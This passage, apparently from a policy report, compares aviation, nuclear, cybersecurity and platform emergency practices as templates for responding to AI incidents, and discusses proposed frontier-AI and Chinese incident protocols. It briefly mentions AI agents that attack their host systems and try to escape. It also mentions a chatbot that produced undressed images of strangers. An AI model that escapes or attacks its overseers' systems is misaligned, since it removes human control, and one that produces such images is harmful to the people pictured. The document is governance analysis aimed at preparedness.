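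An AI developer could use a similar system for its reviews. Staff would not have to work out who was to blame before reporting a surge that nearly got out of control, or a case like Tumbler Ridge, in which reviewers disagreed about calling the police. The system would be far too slow to use during an emergency. Pilots also share an interest in avoiding crashes, but people who misuse AI would read the published lessons to find out what to try next.

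**Nuclear emergency planning** is fastest at the start. An American plant must be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the first indication that it has crossed a set threshold. It then has 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. The senior person on shift can declare the emergency without waiting for executives. Public officials decide whether to evacuate. Plants rehearse with state and local authorities at least every two years.

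AI developers could copy the authority given to the person on shift, the short deadlines and the joint rehearsals. The thresholds would be much harder to copy. Engineers at a nuclear plant can measure temperature, pressure and radiation, and they know fairly well which readings are dangerous. AI developers have no instrument that measures how much fraud a chatbot is helping with, and the people behind the fraud will try to keep any measurement low.

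| Template | Speed | Secrecy | Who holds authority | Best use in an AI protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer emergency teams | Hours for a warning, weeks for a repair | Private until a fix or deadline | Owners of the affected systems | Sharing methods, warning victims |
| Aviation reporting | Weeks to months | Names removed, lessons public | A regulator, separate from the body that receives reports | Review and near misses |
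| Nuclear planning | Minutes | Plans mostly public, security details secret | Shift manager at the plant, public officials outside it | Activation, escalation and drills |
| Platform protocols | Minutes to days | Alerts private, some totals public | The company | Restricting a service with many innocent users |

The platforms' experience is still the most useful for choosing restrictions, because Meta and YouTube decide every day which of their many users are honest. A nuclear operator can shut down a reactor without making that kind of decision.

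### Proposals for AI emergencies

Some researchers doubt that any of these older models fits frontier AI. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and other fields. They argue that older cybersecurity practices alone can't fully address the new threats and that traditional safeguards may not be enough for AI agents. The experts ranked better sharing of information about incidents second in importance. They ranked incident response plans third for cost-effectiveness, but not among the ten most important priorities.

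Their doubts are most convincing about agents that attack the systems they run on, since a conventional security team doesn't expect its own software to try to escape. They are less convincing about misuse by people, because the autumn attackers used known weaknesses and ordinary defences worked where organisations had them. The older practices do lack a role for the company that runs the model, which may see someone preparing to attack a network it has never heard of.

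*The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* treats the problem as one of relations between institutions. The developer has the evidence first but also has commercial reasons to accept a comforting explanation. Under the proposal, the developer would save its records and, where possible, pause access within six hours. An independent evaluator would then check the developer's account. Between 24 and 48 hours after the event, technical experts would explain what had happened, and public officials would decide what risk to accept.

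Separating diagnosis from decision is sensible, and staff busy restoring an older model could easily forget to save the records of the newer one. But the timetable suits a single puzzling event, such as a model that writes a new kind of exploit. During a misuse surge, the developer would have to introduce and adjust several restrictions before the officials met. The officials could review those restrictions and decide about longer-lasting measures, but they couldn't approve each restriction in advance.

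China already has a protocol for ordinary AI services, at least on paper. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI that define ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The guidelines follow the country's usual phases for disasters: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. They recommend that companies automatically monitor a model's inputs and outputs, and assess their own response after an incident.

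*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes strengthening the first two phases. Developers would test models for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to particular safeguards for any model that crossed a threshold. Zhang and colleagues compare this to building codes that prevent fires. They focus more on prevention than on response, since they are concerned with catastrophes, such as an attack with a weapon of mass destruction, for which a response would come too late.

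The emphasis on prevention also suits open-weight models, as Moonshot's decision shows. It helps less with surges like the one on X, where the dangerous ability was simple and well known. A test in December 2025 could have shown that Grok would undress a stranger in a photo, but not that millions of people would see the results and start asking for more.
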